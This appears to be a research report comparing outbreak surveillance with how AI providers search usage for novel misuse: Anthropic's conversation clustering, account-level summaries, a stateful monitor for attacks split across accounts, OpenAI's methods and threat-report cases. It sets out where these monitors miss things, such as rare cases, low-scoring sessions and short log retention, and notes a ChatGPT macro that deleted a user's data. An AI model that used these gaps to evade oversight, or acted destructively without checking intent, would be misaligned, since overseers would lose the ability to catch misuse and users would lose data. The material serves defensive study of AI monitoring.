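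The department chose the 1% threshold partly because its staff could keep up with the resulting investigations. That threshold should produce one false signal per syndrome every 100 days, or about 15 a year for four syndromes. The system also searched for clusters around particular hospitals and zip codes, and these signals were much more common than expected by chance. In the first year it found 25 hospital clusters of respiratory illness or fever, when about seven were expected. Heffernan and colleagues couldn't tell whether the extra clusters were real outbreaks or had some other cause.

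### What the alarms have found

The New York system's best result came in its first winter. On December 25, 2001, it detected a citywide rise in respiratory illness that turned out to be influenza, two weeks before laboratories saw an increase in positive tests and three weeks before sentinel doctors reported more influenza-like illness. The system covered about 40 hospitals in a city of eight million people and cost the department only about $130,000 a year to run.

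The system did badly at finding local outbreaks of stomach illness. Balter and colleagues reviewed the period from November 2001 to August 2004, when it produced 236 signals for diarrhea or vomiting. Of the 98 citywide signals, 73 came during the usual seasonal outbreaks of norovirus and rotavirus. One other increase, after a blackout in August 2003, was probably real. None of the 138 local signals led the department to an outbreak. Over the same period, the department investigated 49 outbreaks of stomach illness that it had heard about in other ways, and the system had detected none of them.

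In 36 of those 49 outbreaks, few or no patients had gone to an emergency department, so no alarm rule could have found these outbreaks in that data. In others, the patients went to hospitals outside the system, arrived over several weeks, or appeared in the log under a group label such as "school incident" that the program couldn't classify.

Balter and colleagues examined a school outbreak in which about 150 children fell ill. Of these, 65 went to the same emergency department, where a doctor reported the outbreak that day. The hospital wasn't part of the surveillance system, so the researchers added its data afterwards and reran the analysis. This produced a significant signal of six diarrhea cases in the school's zip code, where 0.2 were expected. But the health department had seen many larger clusters where no outbreak was found, and staff probably wouldn't have investigated this one.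 Combining vomiting with diarrhea, or looking only at school-age children, would have made the signal stronger, but running every such combination daily would have added 296 signals a year.

Investigating a signal could take more time than the early alarm had saved. On February 16 and 17, 2004, the system counted 1,803 vomiting cases where 1,487 were expected. The department sent 20 specimen kits to clinics, and ten children returned samples, many of them unusable. Four samples tested positive for norovirus, but the results didn't arrive until March 24. When a signal was unclear, staff often waited to see whether it continued the next day, which lost some of the early warning the system was meant to provide.

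CDC was similarly cautious by 2004. Buehler, Hopkins and colleagues wrote in *Framework for Evaluating Public Health Surveillance Systems for Early Detection of Outbreaks* that the usefulness of such systems for early detection "has not been established", and that investigating false alarms could be expensive. Because bioterrorism is so rare, they expected almost no signal to be a real attack, even from a very good system. They also wanted health departments to record how each known outbreak was detected, including those the departments' alarms had missed.

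Health departments also valued the alarm systems for reassurance. New York used its system to check that there was no citywide surge in illness during the 2001 anthrax attacks and the 2004 Republican convention. Buehler and colleagues accepted this as a possible benefit, but only if the system had been shown to detect outbreaks of the size and kind that officials were ruling out. By that standard, New York could reasonably rule out a very large outbreak, but not a small one caused by a contaminated restaurant.

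Later evaluations mostly confirm this pattern. *Evaluation Of The Connecticut Hospital Emergency Department Syndromic Surveillance System* (2022) found the state's system valuable for following norovirus, which doctors there don't have to report. But stomach complaints in emergency departments tended to fall when bacterial gut infections rose, even after the researchers adjusted for season. Reviews can make such systems look better than they are. *Effectiveness of early warning systems in the detection of infectious diseases outbreaks* rates a system that monitored people displaced by Hurricane Harvey as effective, although the system hadn't detected any specific outbreak.

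*Effectiveness of dynamic epidemic intelligence networks for early detection and intervention* (Zhang, 2026) combined results from 34 studies and estimated that 36% of alerts were true (95% confidence interval 14% to 66%). The systems detected 91% of outbreaks overall but only 30% of Ebola outbreaks. These averages deserve little weight because the share of true alerts ranged from 5.6% in a community system for Ebola in Sierra Leone to 95.3% in a system in Yemen, and one of the paper's tables includes what looks like leftover chatbot text.

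More data can make alarms less useful. Delphi, a research group at Carnegie Mellon University, monitors up to five million health data points a day for outbreaks and reporting errors. The conventional alarms it tried produced tens of thousands of alerts a day. Joshi, Gormley and colleagues (2025), in *An AI-Based Public Health Data Monitoring System*, report that reviewers gave up on the alerts and looked at whatever seemed important, such as something in the news. They couldn't tell whether a day was quiet or a threshold was badly set. The group then replaced the alarms with a list that ranked data points by how far they departed from expectations, so reviewers could start at the top and stop when the results were no longer interesting. This made reviewers 54 times as efficient over a three-month trial. Many of the anomalies they look for are reporting errors, so the trial doesn't show that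 ranking finds outbreaks sooner.

### Searching news and rumors

Event-based surveillance looks for descriptions of unusual events in news stories, social media and messages from local observers. It doesn't need a count or a diagnosis, so it can pick up a new disease from reports of "mysterious deaths" or "strange pneumonia". Editors with medical expertise check and comment on what ProMED publishes. On December 30, 2019, ProMED carried one of the first international notices of COVID-19, after a contact passed on discussions from Chinese social media. The Global Public Health Intelligence Network, run by Canada's public health agency, collects news in nine languages, and HealthMap does much the same in 15 languages with more automation.

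These systems developed while detection was getting faster. Chan and colleagues (2010) examined 281 outbreaks that the World Health Organization (WHO) had verified between 1996 and 2009. The median time from the start of an outbreak was 23 days to its discovery and 32 days to the first public report. Discovery became about 7.3% faster each year. MDedge's *Widespread infection outbreaks pose biggest detection challenge* reports one of the researchers as saying that the median had fallen from 30 days in 1996 to 14 in 2008, but that nobody had yet proved that faster detection led to better outcomes.

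A follow-up study, *Global Capacity for Emerging Infectious Disease Detection, 1996–2014* (Kluberg, Mekaru and colleagues, 2016), extended the data to 2014 and found that progress had slowed. Over the whole period, the median time to discovery was 20 days, and the median time to a public report was still 32 days. But no outbreak after mid-2007 took more than 102 days to discover, whereas two or three a year had before then.

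It is hard to say how much of the improvement came from searching the news. Internet access also spread, many countries became richer, and SARS pushed governments to improve their own systems. Kluberg and colleagues found that outbreaks were discovered much faster after new WHO reporting rules took effect in June 2007, but when they tried other dividing dates, the difference was greatest for 2005, before the rules applied. Event-based systems can only find what somebody has already noticed and mentioned. They shorten the time between local and international awareness, which may explain why they help less in places with few doctors or journalists. Adhiambo reported that in Chan and colleagues' data, discovery took about 30 days in Africa and four in the Western Pacific.

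More recent figures look better, though they aren't directly comparable. About half the world's countries have adopted or are moving toward the 7-1-7 target, which allows seven days to detect an outbreak, one to notify the authorities and seven to complete the first response. The 7-1-7 Alliance's *How 7‑1‑7 adoption is shaping outbreak performance in five countries* (2026) draws on 1,680 outbreaks and concludes that no health system meets the target every time. AFENET's *Strengthening outbreak detection and response in Tanzania* reports a median time to detection of 4.5 days in five regions of the country. Only 42.9% of events there met all three parts of the target, and detection was the main weakness.

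### Linking scattered cases by fingerprint

Some outbreaks are too spread out for doctors to notice or for ordinary case counts to reveal. If a food company ships contaminated spinach to 20 states, each state may see only two or three extra infections. In 1993, undercooked hamburgers from one restaurant chain infected hundreds of people in several western states with a dangerous strain of E. coli. CDC and state laboratories set up PulseNet in 1996 to detect such scattered outbreaks.

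When a patient's sample contains bacteria such as salmonella, E. coli or listeria, a PulseNet laboratory records the bacteria's genetic fingerprint. Laboratories at first cut the DNA with an enzyme and compared the fragments, but they now read nearly the whole genome, which separates similar strains much better. They put the results in a shared national database. If patients in different states have nearly identical bacteria, they may have eaten the same food, so investigators interview them to look for one they have in common. Two infections that share a very rare fingerprint can be stronger evidence of an outbreak than 20 unrelated infections.

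Scharff and colleagues (2016), in *An Economic Evaluation of PulseNet*, estimated that the network prevents about 270,000 illnesses a year and saves about $500 million in medical costs and lost work. Public health agencies spend roughly $7 million a year on PulseNet. Most of the benefit comes from food companies improving their practices, partly because investigators are now more likely to trace an outbreak back to them, and only a small part comes from quicker recalls. The figures are uncertain because they depend on separating PulseNet's effect from other improvements in food safety, but the benefits could be much smaller and still exceed the cost.

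PulseNet can find an outbreak that no doctor suspected, which makes it the strongest counterexample to the idea that alert people detect outbreaks. It relies on laboratories already knowing how to grow and compare the bacteria, so it finds new outbreaks of familiar germs and would not have found AIDS. An AI provider could similarly look for the same unusual wording or instructions in apparently unrelated accounts. This might reveal a coordinated campaign before anyone understood its purpose, as long as the people behind it reused their material.

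### Outbreaks that nobody detected

All of this evidence comes from outbreaks that somebody eventually found. Investigators of the Afghan malaria outbreak that the radio operator reported learned that a similar one had gone undetected two or three years earlier. Genetic analysis has shown that polio spread unnoticed for a year or more in several fragile states, even though health agencies search for polio more intensively than for almost any other disease. *Evaluating Hospital-Based Surveillance for Outbreak Detection in Bangladesh* estimated that surveillance hospitals would detect only about a quarter of severe neurological cases among people living 10 kilometers away, and a fifth of fatal respiratory cases.

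Outbreaks that nobody discovered have no discovery date, so the published median delays leave them out and look too short. Kluberg and colleagues also excluded deliberate attacks, food poisoning and isolated cases, so their figures provide little information about the events that most resemble misuse.

Accounts of past outbreaks may make alert doctors look more reliable than they are. We know which doctor recognized anthrax, but nobody counts the doctors who saw the first case of something new and treated it as an ordinary infection. Tests of statistical alarms on old data are also biased in the alarms' favor, because researchers already know when the outbreak happened and can choose the data source that shows it best. Balter and colleagues cite several studies suggesting that drug sales or laboratory requests would have revealed waterborne outbreaks weeks earlier, but a health department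 watching all those sources at the time would also have had to investigate their false alarms.

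## How do AI providers search usage for misuse nobody has defined?

AI providers that describe this kind of search mostly have a model summarize conversations, then have staff look for odd patterns in the summaries. Anthropic Insights, the best-documented tool, groups similar conversations from many accounts. Anthropic also summarizes what individual accounts do over time, and OpenAI has searched for conversations in which users became unhappy. Academic researchers have tested stateful monitoring, which keeps a record of earlier activity and links suspicious sessions across accounts while they are still going on. The published tests measure how well these methods summarize conversations, sort familiar topics or catch known harms, but not what share of new misuse they would find.

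### How Anthropic Insights sorts conversations

Insights starts with a set of conversations, usually a random sample. Tamkin and colleagues describe what happens next:

1. A model answers the same question about every conversation, such as what task the user wants done. The answer is a short summary that leaves out private details. Ordinary software adds simple facts, such as the number of messages.
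2. Another model converts each answer into an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents its meaning. Answers with similar meanings get similar numbers even if they share few words.
3. An algorithm called k-means sorts the embeddings into a chosen number of groups, often thousands. It picks a center for each group, assigns every answer to the nearest center, moves each center to the average of its group, and repeats until the groups settle.
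4. A model reads a sample of the answers in each group and writes a title and a short description.
5. The tool arranges the groups in a hierarchy, so that an analyst can start with a few dozen broad categories and work down to narrow ones.

For example, the researchers ran the tool on a public collection of chats, including one in which a user wanted a caption for a video about marketing. The tool put that chat in a group about writing social media captions. That group was part of a larger category for social media content, which was part of a still larger one for digital marketing.

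The analyst sees the groups on a map or as a tree, and can color them by facts such as how fast each is growing or how often the model refused. Someone browsing the writing category might notice a large group of formulaic articles written to rank highly in search engines, and pass it to the safety team.

The question asked in step 1 determines which conversations are grouped together. A fraudster's letters about parcels, taxes and bank accounts will probably be split into three groups if the question is about subject matter, but may be put in one if it is about what each letter tries to make the reader do. An analyst who doesn't know what the misuse looks like has to guess which question to ask, or try several.

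K-means also assigns every answer to its nearest center, so it has no group for answers that don't fit anywhere. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that it can group rare topics badly and that the tool isn't useful for finding a single example of extreme misuse. A provider could reduce this problem by listing the answers furthest from their nearest center, much as vets can report cases that match no known disease.

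The minimum group sizes that protect privacy in research don't apply in safety investigations, and the few staff with access can trace a group back to individual accounts. But a small fraud campaign would still have to form a recognizable group to be noticed. Tamkin and colleagues assume about 100 conversations per group in their cost estimates, and k-means would probably mix five fraudulent letters with ordinary ones in groups that large.

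### How accurate the groups are

Anthropic's staff first checked the steps by hand. They read 200 conversations, half chosen at random and half flagged by automated safety tools, and judged 96% of the summaries accurate. Most of the errors were in long conversations about several topics, where the summary left out some of the user's requests but usually kept the more harmful ones.

They also reviewed 5,904 assignments of conversations to groups. On average, about 3% of the conversations in a group didn't clearly belong there. The titles were accurate for 99% of the groups made from random conversations and 96% of those made from flagged ones. The most common fault in the flagged groups was a title that was too vague about the type of harm. An analyst who sees only a vague title may overlook novel misuse by assuming that the group contains something familiar.

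To test the whole process, the researchers generated 19,476 artificial conversations on 20 known subjects, in 15 languages. Insights placed 94% of them under the right subject, compared with 5% for random guessing, and its accuracy was above 92% in every language. On a second set of 19,488 conversations about 18 harmful or unethical subjects, accuracy fell to 84%. The researchers blame this partly on Claude's tendency to avoid such material, which probably also made the artificial conversations worse. Some of the subjects also overlapped, such as conspiracy theories and false health claims.

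These tests were easier than a search for new misuse. The researchers gave the tool the list of correct subjects to match its groups to, while an analyst looking for something new has no list. Each subject also had about 1,000 conversations on average, so the results show how well Insights sorts common topics, but not whether it would separate out a scheme that accounts for five conversations in 250,000.

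Without the list of subjects, the tool's groups mostly made sense. Requests for help with academic cheating went mainly into a category about cheating and avoiding detection. But the tool put many questions about geopolitics in a category that covered both explaining complex topics and fixing technology.

### What Anthropic's safety team found

Anthropic has used Insights to find misuse that no check of individual conversations would have revealed. In one case, many accounts were asking for search-engine keywords on the same topic, but none of the conversations broke Anthropic's rules. Staff investigated, concluded that somebody was running the accounts automatically and in coordination to produce search-engine spam, and closed them.

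In another case, many accounts used the same elaborate prompt to draw Claude into sexually explicit role-play. Anthropic doesn't usually close an account for one such violation, but it closed these because they were coordinated. A third search found heavy traffic from several accounts reselling access to Claude without permission. According to Tamkin and colleagues, a simple search for matching text would have missed several of these schemes, but Insights grouped the conversations by meaning.

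In each case, Insights flagged a suspicious group, and a few authorized staff read conversations from it before deciding whether to close any accounts. Anthropic doesn't act automatically on the groups alone.

These cases are good evidence that grouping can expose coordination, but weaker evidence that it finds new kinds of harm. Spam, sexual content and unauthorized resale were familiar problems, and Anthropic already had rules against them. The descriptions also leave out how many accounts were involved and how long each scheme had been running, so readers can't calculate the detection lag.

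Anthropic also ran Insights when it expected risks it hadn't predicted. In October 2024 it released a version of Claude that could operate a computer, for example by clicking buttons and typing into other programs. Staff had tried to predict the risks but knew they couldn't predict them all. They used Claude to pick out conversations in which it was operating a computer, grouped those conversations, and used the results to adjust their safeguards and act against some accounts.

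Before the 2024 US elections, they did the same with conversations about politics and voting. Most of the groups were harmless, such as explanations of the US political system. Some led to further searches and a limited reading of conversations, and Anthropic closed some accounts. Most of the election activity it removed was ordinary campaign work, such as writing promotional material, which its rules already prohibited. The search therefore mostly found known kinds of violation, though finding nothing stranger may also have been useful. Tamkin and colleagues warn that Insights can't prove that a type of misuse is absent, because it makes errors and misusers may deliberately evade it.

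### Finding gaps in existing classifiers

Insights can also show what a provider's classifiers miss. Tamkin and colleagues grouped 500,000 random conversations from two weeks in late 2024, and Claude scored each conversation from 1 to 5 for how concerning it was. The researchers then compared each group's average score with the share of its conversations that Anthropic's classifiers had flagged.

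The correlation between the two measures was 0.71, so variation in one accounts for about half of the variation in the other (0.71 squared is about 0.5). The two methods broadly agreed on which groups were troubling, but disagreed often enough to make the exceptions worth examining.

Groups of conversations with high scores and few flags pointed to misuse that the classifiers were missing. The classifiers often failed to flag requests to translate sexually explicit text, even though Anthropic's rules covered them. They flagged 60% of conversations in a group about writing uncensored novels with extreme sexual and violent content, and 31% in a group about unrestricted role-play on sensitive themes. Users in the missed conversations didn't necessarily get what they wanted, because Claude may have refused.

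Groups with low scores but many flags suggested false alarms. The classifiers had flagged requests for help with résumés, perhaps because résumés contain so much personal information. They had also flagged programming questions that touched on security, and combat statistics for Dungeons & Dragons monsters.

This comparison treats Claude's scores as correct. Their rank correlation of 0.84 with staff's own ratings of 200 conversations gives some support for that. But if Claude and the classifiers both consider a new kind of misuse harmless, the comparison will miss it. Capture-recapture has the same problem when two lists tend to miss the same patients.

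Averaging over groups can also hide rare cases. If 995 of a group's 1,000 conversations score 1 and five score 5, the average is 1.02, which looks almost perfectly safe. The method is therefore much better at finding a whole category that the classifiers handle badly, such as translation, than at finding a few dangerous conversations in an ordinary category.

### When the descriptions mislead

Insights' descriptions are a model's interpretations, and they can be wrong in ways that affect a search. In August 2026, Anthropic published the guidance it had written for outside researchers using the tool.

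One problem is that a model required to answer a question about every conversation will answer even when the conversation contains no relevant evidence. In an example Anthropic invented, the model is asked about each user's attitude to running. It might conclude that a user who asks for book recommendations dislikes running, because reading involves sitting still. Likewise, if Claude is asked what went wrong in each conversation, it will find a fault in every one, making problems look more common and more serious than they are.

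Anthropic suggests allowing "nothing notable" as an answer, or asking the question only about conversations that a separate classifier has flagged. The second option doesn't suit a search for novel misuse, which has no classifier of its own.

The descriptions also tend to overstate harm. Anthropic instructs the model to slightly prefer titles that clearly describe harmful behavior, and Claude already tends to name a problem when asked to look for one. It can label legal guidance "uncredentialed legal advice" and agreement with a user "uncritical sycophancy". Titles often reflect the most alarming conversations in a group instead of the typical ones.

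Like a loose definition of suspected cases, this bias may be acceptable in a first search for leads. But it makes a group's size a poor measure of how common a harm is, and Anthropic strongly advises against using the groups that way. It recommends measuring frequency by sorting conversations into fixed categories, and using the open-ended groups to understand what those categories contain.

Results also depend on how researchers word their questions. Anthropic (2026) explains that a badly worded question can sort conversations into misleading categories, and that the errors are hard to catch because nobody can read the underlying conversations. Anthropic's own researchers deal with this by revising their questions over several weeks. The outside researchers instead tested theirs on WildChat, a public collection of conversations they could read. But people use AI more casually and creatively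 in WildChat, and some questions that worked well there produced misleading categories for Claude's users. Anthropic withheld all the answers to one of Oxford's questions because it strongly suspected the wording had made the descriptions misleading.

A safety team is in a better position because its authorized staff can read conversations from a group that looks suspicious and find out if the group's description is wrong. They are much less likely to discover that a harmful group has been described as harmless, since nobody has a reason to open a group with a dull title. A provider could estimate how often that happens by having staff read a random sample of conversations from harmless-looking groups, but they would be reading the conversations of people the provider had no reason to suspect.

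The groups also change between runs on the same data, and small differences in how Claude phrases its summaries can split one topic into several. If a group doubles in size from one week to the next, the cause may be a new scheme or a change in how the tool divided the data. The tool puts each conversation in only one group, although Anthropic estimated in May 2026 that about 10% of conversations on Claude.ai covered several topics.

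The 2024 accuracy figures don't establish how serious these problems are. Anthropic points out that the figures came from questions about a conversation's topic, and that the paper didn't validate questions about Claude's behavior or users' emotions. A question about whether a user seems to be deceiving somebody would probably need its own test.

### Summarizing one account at a time

Anthropic also looks for unusual patterns within a single account. Someone who asks Claude to click a button on a website might be testing the site or running a click farm, which defrauds advertisers with fake clicks. Anthropic can't tell which from one request, but it might from several hundred. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, by Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, describes how Anthropic dealt with this problem after Claude gained the ability to operate a computer.

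A model first summarizes each interaction, which may contain hundreds of thousands of tokens (pieces of words) along with screenshots. The summary is a few hundred tokens long and records what the user seemed to want, any effects outside the conversation and which languages appeared. A model then reads hundreds of these summaries, usually from one user, and writes a report on the overall pattern. The report gives a level of harm and cites particular interactions, so a reviewer can check the evidence without reading everything.

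The model works from a written list of potential harms, but it is also instructed to report clearly harmful activity that isn't on the list. This is like a disease notification form with a box for anything else that looks alarming. The instruction worked at least once, when the system flagged attempts to buy ingredients and components for explosives, which the list didn't explicitly cover.

Those attempts may have come from people testing the system. Sumers and colleagues say the most harmful activity they had seen, excluding known testers, was a limited amount of advertising spam on online marketplaces, and trying to buy explosive ingredients would surely be worse. A model would also recognize explosives as dangerous without a list of harms. The example shows that such a list needn't be complete, but it provides little evidence about schemes that look harmless to the model.

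Staff compared a sample of the interaction summaries with the originals. They judged 96% of the summaries accurate enough, and 98% complete enough, to decide whether an interaction was harmful. Reports on whole patterns of use are harder to check because they contain more interpretation. When a reviewer agreed that a report suggested a violation, they read the cited interactions and a random sample of the others. The team used these judgments to measure the system's false alarms and misses, but the February 2025 post doesn't give the figures and says only that the reports were highly reliable.

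Insights can connect many accounts that each do very little, while these reports can describe in detail what the user of one account is doing. Neither method is designed to stop an ongoing scheme that somebody has divided among several accounts.

### Connecting sessions across accounts in real time

Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, built a monitor for that purpose. They studied AI agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out tasks in many steps. If somebody divides a cyberattack among several accounts, each agent may appear to be doing ordinary engineering work. A standard monitor checks one session at a time, so it cannot detect that the sessions are parts of one attack.

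Grouping all sessions again after every new request, as a tool like Insights would have to, is too slow for live traffic. The stateful monitor instead keeps a running set of clusters and updates it as requests arrive, which computer scientists call stream clustering. For each request, it does the following:

1. A standard monitor reads the session so far and gives it a suspicion score from 0 to 1.
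2. The system converts the session into an embedding, e, and compares it with the center of every existing cluster, c. It measures similarity by e · c, which means multiplying the two lists of numbers item by item and adding up the results.
3. If the best match is similar enough, the session joins that cluster and the center shifts slightly toward it. Otherwise the session starts a new cluster.
4. The cluster keeps a list of its suspicious sessions, without duplicates, in order of their scores.
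5. If the new request is fairly suspicious by itself, or if the highest scores in the cluster add up to more than a set threshold, a second model reads the request alongside the most suspicious related sessions. It then allows or refuses the request.

Suppose a standard monitor refuses requests that score 0.8 or more (the numbers are invented). It would allow five sessions, each from a different account, with scores of 0.5, 0.5, 0.45, 0.4 and 0.4. But if the sessions fall in the same cluster, their combined score of 2.25 would exceed a threshold of 2, and the second model would read them together.

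Comparing a new session with a few thousand cluster centers takes far less work than comparing it with a million earlier sessions. The second model read only a small share of requests, so about 99% of traffic had almost no added delay.

To test the monitor, the researchers simulated attacks on 50 hacking exercises, spread each attack over several accounts, and hid the attacks in harmless traffic from coding agents and web chats. They used either 10 or 100 harmless conversations for every harmful one, and repeated the test five times with different harmless traffic. The stateful and standard monitors both used GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model, with the same written rule against hacking. An attack counted as detected if the monitor refused at least one of its harmful requests.

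| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Campaigns detected | Harmless conversations with a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Stateful | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 10 | Standard | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 100 | Stateful, stricter threshold | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Standard | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Stateful, looser threshold | 85.0% | 4.30% |
| 100 | Standard | 85.0% | 9.01% |

The stateful monitor detected more campaigns for the same number of false alarms, and raised about half as many false alarms for the same number of detections. It also detected campaigns about 30% earlier.

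The false-alarm rates are far too high for a large provider. One version of the test had 272 harmful conversations and 27,200 harmless ones, so a rate of 1.47% means about 400 refusals of harmless users. At that rate, 100 million harmless conversations would produce nearly 1.5 million refusals. Real misuse is also much rarer than in the test. If 2,000 of 100 million conversations are fraudulent, there are about 50,000 harmless ones for each fraudulent one, compared with 100 for each harmful one in the test. A provider would need much stricter thresholds and would detect fewer campaigns. Brown and colleagues found that the stateful monitor's advantage persisted but narrowed as harmless traffic grew.

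The researchers also had six people try to defeat the monitor over two months, with full knowledge of how it worked. Their attempts exposed two faults. Related sessions could end up in neighboring clusters, which delayed a review, and ambiguous sessions could stay on a cluster's list too long, which caused false alarms. The researchers changed the monitor to check several nearby clusters at once and to give the second model only the strongest evidence.

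Unexpectedly, the monitor also caught people who were only trying to get around a model's restrictions with prompts. They tended to reuse variations of the same approach, even from new accounts, so each attempt made the next easier to recognize. PulseNet relies on similar repetition. Brown and colleagues don't claim to have solved the problem, since a determined attacker can still hide evidence and finish part of a task.

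The monitor's main limitation for novel misuse is that it starts from a rule about a known harm. It can detect hacking that somebody has divided up in a new way. But if the standard monitor scores every session near zero, the scores in the cluster will never reach the threshold, however many accounts take part. Whenever a cluster grew unusually fast, a provider could ask the second model a broader question, such as whether the sessions seem to serve a hidden common purpose. That would be closer to an open-ended search, but would probably produce many more false alarms.

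### What OpenAI, Google and Microsoft have documented

OpenAI has published a method for finding problems it didn't anticipate, but the method looks for misbehavior by the model rather than by users. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) assumes that people react when a model fails them, even if they don't complain. A model reads past ChatGPT conversations from users whose settings allow it, looks for signs that the user's mood got worse, and considers whether ChatGPT caused this. Models then group the problems and summarize the common themes.

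Conversations in which the user's mood got worse were about twice as likely to contain violations of OpenAI's rules for its models. In one, a user asked for a spreadsheet macro, and ChatGPT, without checking what the user meant, wrote one that deleted entire rows. The mistake became obvious only when the user reported that their data was gone. The groups also reproduced known differences between OpenAI's models, such as complaints that GPT-5 was less warm than GPT-4o. This is a useful check, but only on familiar problems.

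Like user reports, a search that starts from unhappy users will miss most deliberate misuse. The search did find one possible scam, in which a user wanted help rewriting messages that begged another person for a gift card. The model seems to have wrongly attributed the distress in the messages to the user. Sheahan calls the find "a fortunate catch".

A model could run a similar search using clues other than the user's mood. It could look for conversations in which the stated purpose changed partway through, or in which the user seemed to be writing to someone under a false identity. Any such clue is still a guess about what misuse looks like, but a much broader guess than building a classifier requires.

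OpenAI has said less about how it looks for misuse by people. In an October 2025 report, it said it focuses on "patterns of threat actor behavior rather than isolated model interactions", as Gizmodo reported. OpenAI also acknowledged in the report that some requests, such as translating text, modifying code or creating a website, could be innocent or abusive depending on the context, which is a reason to look at patterns. BGR's *OpenAI Monitors ChatGPT Chats To Keep Everyone Safe* notes that the company doesn't explain in detail how it flags abuse. These statements don't show whether OpenAI finds the patterns through an open-ended search, by following up tips or by examining accounts that a classifier has flagged.

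In August 2026 OpenAI announced Private Safety Processing, a system for business customers whose data it has promised not to keep. *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that the existing safeguards for these customers check each interaction separately. The new system looks for patterns across related interactions, while the content stays on the customer's own computers or in storage that only the customer can unlock. OpenAI's staff see only the category and severity of an alert. The customer can investigate further and choose whether to share anything.

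The announcement gives no detection rates and doesn't explain how the system decides which interactions are related. An alert that consists of a category and a severity also suits known misuse better than new misuse. If the system found something strange, it might report no more than "other, high severity". OpenAI's staff couldn't read the conversations to work out what it was, so they would depend on the customer to tell them.

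Any search for patterns needs a record of earlier activity, and providers limit how long they keep one. OpenAI's developer documentation gives 30 days as the usual limit for the logs it uses to monitor abuse by customers who connect their own software to its models. OpenAI can keep them longer if the law requires it or if this is needed to protect its services or other people from harm. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reports that Anthropic introduced a 30-day retention policy for business customers who wanted to use Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Channel Insider's *OpenAI Challenges Anthropic’s Data Retention Approach With a Privacy-Focused Alternative*, Anthropic considered this essential for detecting coordinated attacks that involve many requests. Anthropic has since planned an alternative in which some customers store the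 records themselves.

Thirty days of logs may be enough to connect the parts of a week-long attack, but something new can take longer to notice. SARS was recognized three months after it began. If a provider took that long to recognize a scheme and had kept only 30 days of logs, it couldn't see how the scheme started or who took part at first. It would also have little history for judging whether the current level of activity was unusual.

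Some related work at Microsoft and Google is public. Tamkin and colleagues cite a 2024 study that sorted 80,000 conversations with Microsoft's Bing Copilot into 25 broad categories. The study examined what people use the product for, but the same approach could support a search for misuse. Brown and colleagues cite detectors built for Google's Gemini models as an example of monitors that score one session at a time. Google's threat intelligence group also publishes reports on how attackers use AI.

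Even a very good search of one company's records would miss part of many schemes. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) draws on two years of investigations and concludes that harmful activity seldom stays on one platform. People combine AI with websites and social media accounts, and in one of OpenAI's cases a Chinese influence operator used models from more than one company. If each company sees only one stage of such an operation, they may all see ordinary requests, such as translating a text or building a website.

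## How well have AI providers detected new misuse so far?

AI providers have caught spies, fraudsters and propagandists using their models, but their published reports don't show what share of new misuse they catch. The reports often leave out when an operation began and what led to its discovery. Among the operations whose length can be estimated, some had been running for more than two months when they were caught. Most operations used familiar methods, although AI now does much more of the work than it did in most of the cases reported in 2025.

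### What the threat reports record

Providers publish threat reports on some of the operations they have stopped. These reports are the closest equivalent for AI misuse to a record of past outbreaks. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas: cyberattacks, influence operations, surveillance, fraud, biology, conventional weapons and illicit distillation (secretly using one model's answers to train another). OpenAI publishes several reports a year, and Google published one on distillation in 2026.

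The table shows five of Anthropic's cases and, in the last row, one from OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026).

| Operation | What triggered detection | How long it had run | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data thieves using a stolen API key | Not stated | About three weeks on that key | A break-in at a French retail chain and further attacks on a nonprofit |
| Activist attacking European political groups | Not stated | A month | Access to at least 14 of 42 targets, and theft of party donor and member records |
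| Russian propaganda in the Central African Republic | A tip from the investigative project All Eyes on Wagner | Not stated | Daily radio broadcasts and forged government documents |
| Covert AI service for virus researchers | A classifier blocked a grant application | Not stated | None stated, but the research continued after the ban |
| Network of fake dating apps | Not stated | At least two weeks | At least 25,000 people talked to AI personas; losses not stated |
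| "Date Bait" romance scam | Not stated | Not stated | Probably hundreds of victims a month, judging by the scammers' own messages |

An API key is a code that lets a customer's software use a model, with the use billed to that customer. The data thieves were suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing companies' data and demanding payment. They took AI keys from companies they had broken into and used one of the keys to attack other organizations. At first, their activity would have looked like the rightful owner's. Anthropic doesn't say who noticed, so the three weeks may not be a detection lag. The owner may have canceled the key, or the thieves may have moved on to another.

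In the case of the virus researchers, a detector for a known danger led to the discovery of something unexpected. In May 2026, Anthropic's biology classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for research that would have made chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, spread more easily and evade the immune system better. Staff investigated further because the work was to take place at a military research institute. They found a platform that gave dozens of researchers covert access to Claude from countries where Anthropic doesn't offer it. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator was back within days.

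Anthropic gives the most information about detection for the nine influence operations it reported. Two investigations began with outside tips, one from All Eyes on Wagner and one from OpenAI. Anthropic attributes two other discoveries to "internal detections" and five to its own investigations, without explaining what prompted them. It doesn't say what led it to discover the cyberattacks. In its 2004 framework for evaluating outbreak detection, CDC asked health departments to record how each known outbreak was discovered, and AI providers could easily do the same.

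OpenAI's reports have similar gaps. Its investigation into a Russian operation that planted articles on African news sites began with a lead from Meta. In another case, scammers in Cambodia happened to send one of their text messages to an OpenAI investigator, but OpenAI doesn't say whether that is how it found them.

A few of Anthropic's cases include enough dates to put limits on the detection lag. A French advertising agency used Claude to fill about 70 fake news sites, which published nearly identical articles within three minutes of one another on September 11, 2025. The period covered by Anthropic's report implies that it stopped the operation in December at the earliest, which would be at least 11 weeks later. The network had published at least 8,913 articles before it was stopped. Anthropic says it acted "early", by which it means before the sites had built a real audience.

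A former editor of the Russian outlet Sputnik Moldova spread false claims about Moldova's president before the country's election on September 28, 2025. By the same reasoning, Anthropic must have removed the editor at least two months after the vote.

Other cases went better. A group of Russian freelancers began building software for a swarm of attack drones in mid-May 2026, so Anthropic must have stopped them within about three and a half months. It also banned a surveillance company's account in June 2026, while the company was still piloting its product, and found no evidence that anyone had used the product's later stages against real targets.

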